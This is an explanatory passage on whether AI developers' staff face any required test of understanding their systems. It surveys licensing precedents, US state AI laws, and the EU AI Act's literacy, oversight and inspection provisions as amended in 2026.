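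Pilots have to know what the aircraft is doing and be able to take over when something fails, but they don't have to hold a course more steadily than the autopilot. Licences for pilots and reactor operators cover the people who operate the machines, not those who design them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such licences concern machines whose principles are well understood. An examiner knows what a reactor operator should do when cooling fails, but for many questions about an AI model, nobody could supply the correct answer.

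Medicine regulation is a closer precedent for rules on releasing AI systems. Under European law, a manufacturer can't sell a batch of a medicine until a named person with set qualifications has certified it. Banks have had similar checks on the mathematical models they use to make decisions. But when American bank regulators revised their guidance on such models in 2026, they excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing.

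Recent American state laws regulate the conduct of the largest AI developers but don't require tests of their staff's knowledge. California's law of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require these developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois passed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite the New York and Illinois acts, know of no published scheme that would let leading AI developers continue their work only if staff show that they understand what they are building.

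The EU's AI Act goes further towards requiring competence, but the EU has recently weakened one of its duties and postponed others. Article 4 used to require companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 replaced this with a duty to support its development. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty didn't suit every company and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

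Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires competent people to be assigned to do so. These rules won't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 14 also doesn't specify how well the overseers must understand the system.

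These duties would not cover most of the people a comprehension audit would examine. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The competent overseer might be a recruiter who uses the finished system, while the engineers who trained it would have no equivalent duty to understand their work. By the time the Act applied to a system, its developer might already have used it for months to build its successor.

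The amendments give the AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the Act, one power that resembles an oral examination. When it inspects a company under its supervision, its officials may ask staff to explain relevant facts and documents and may record the answers. It may also appoint independent experts and auditors to help. A company that refuses the inspection faces daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. It can also be fined for giving false answers, but the regulation sets no penalty for staff who honestly reply that they don't know how their system works.
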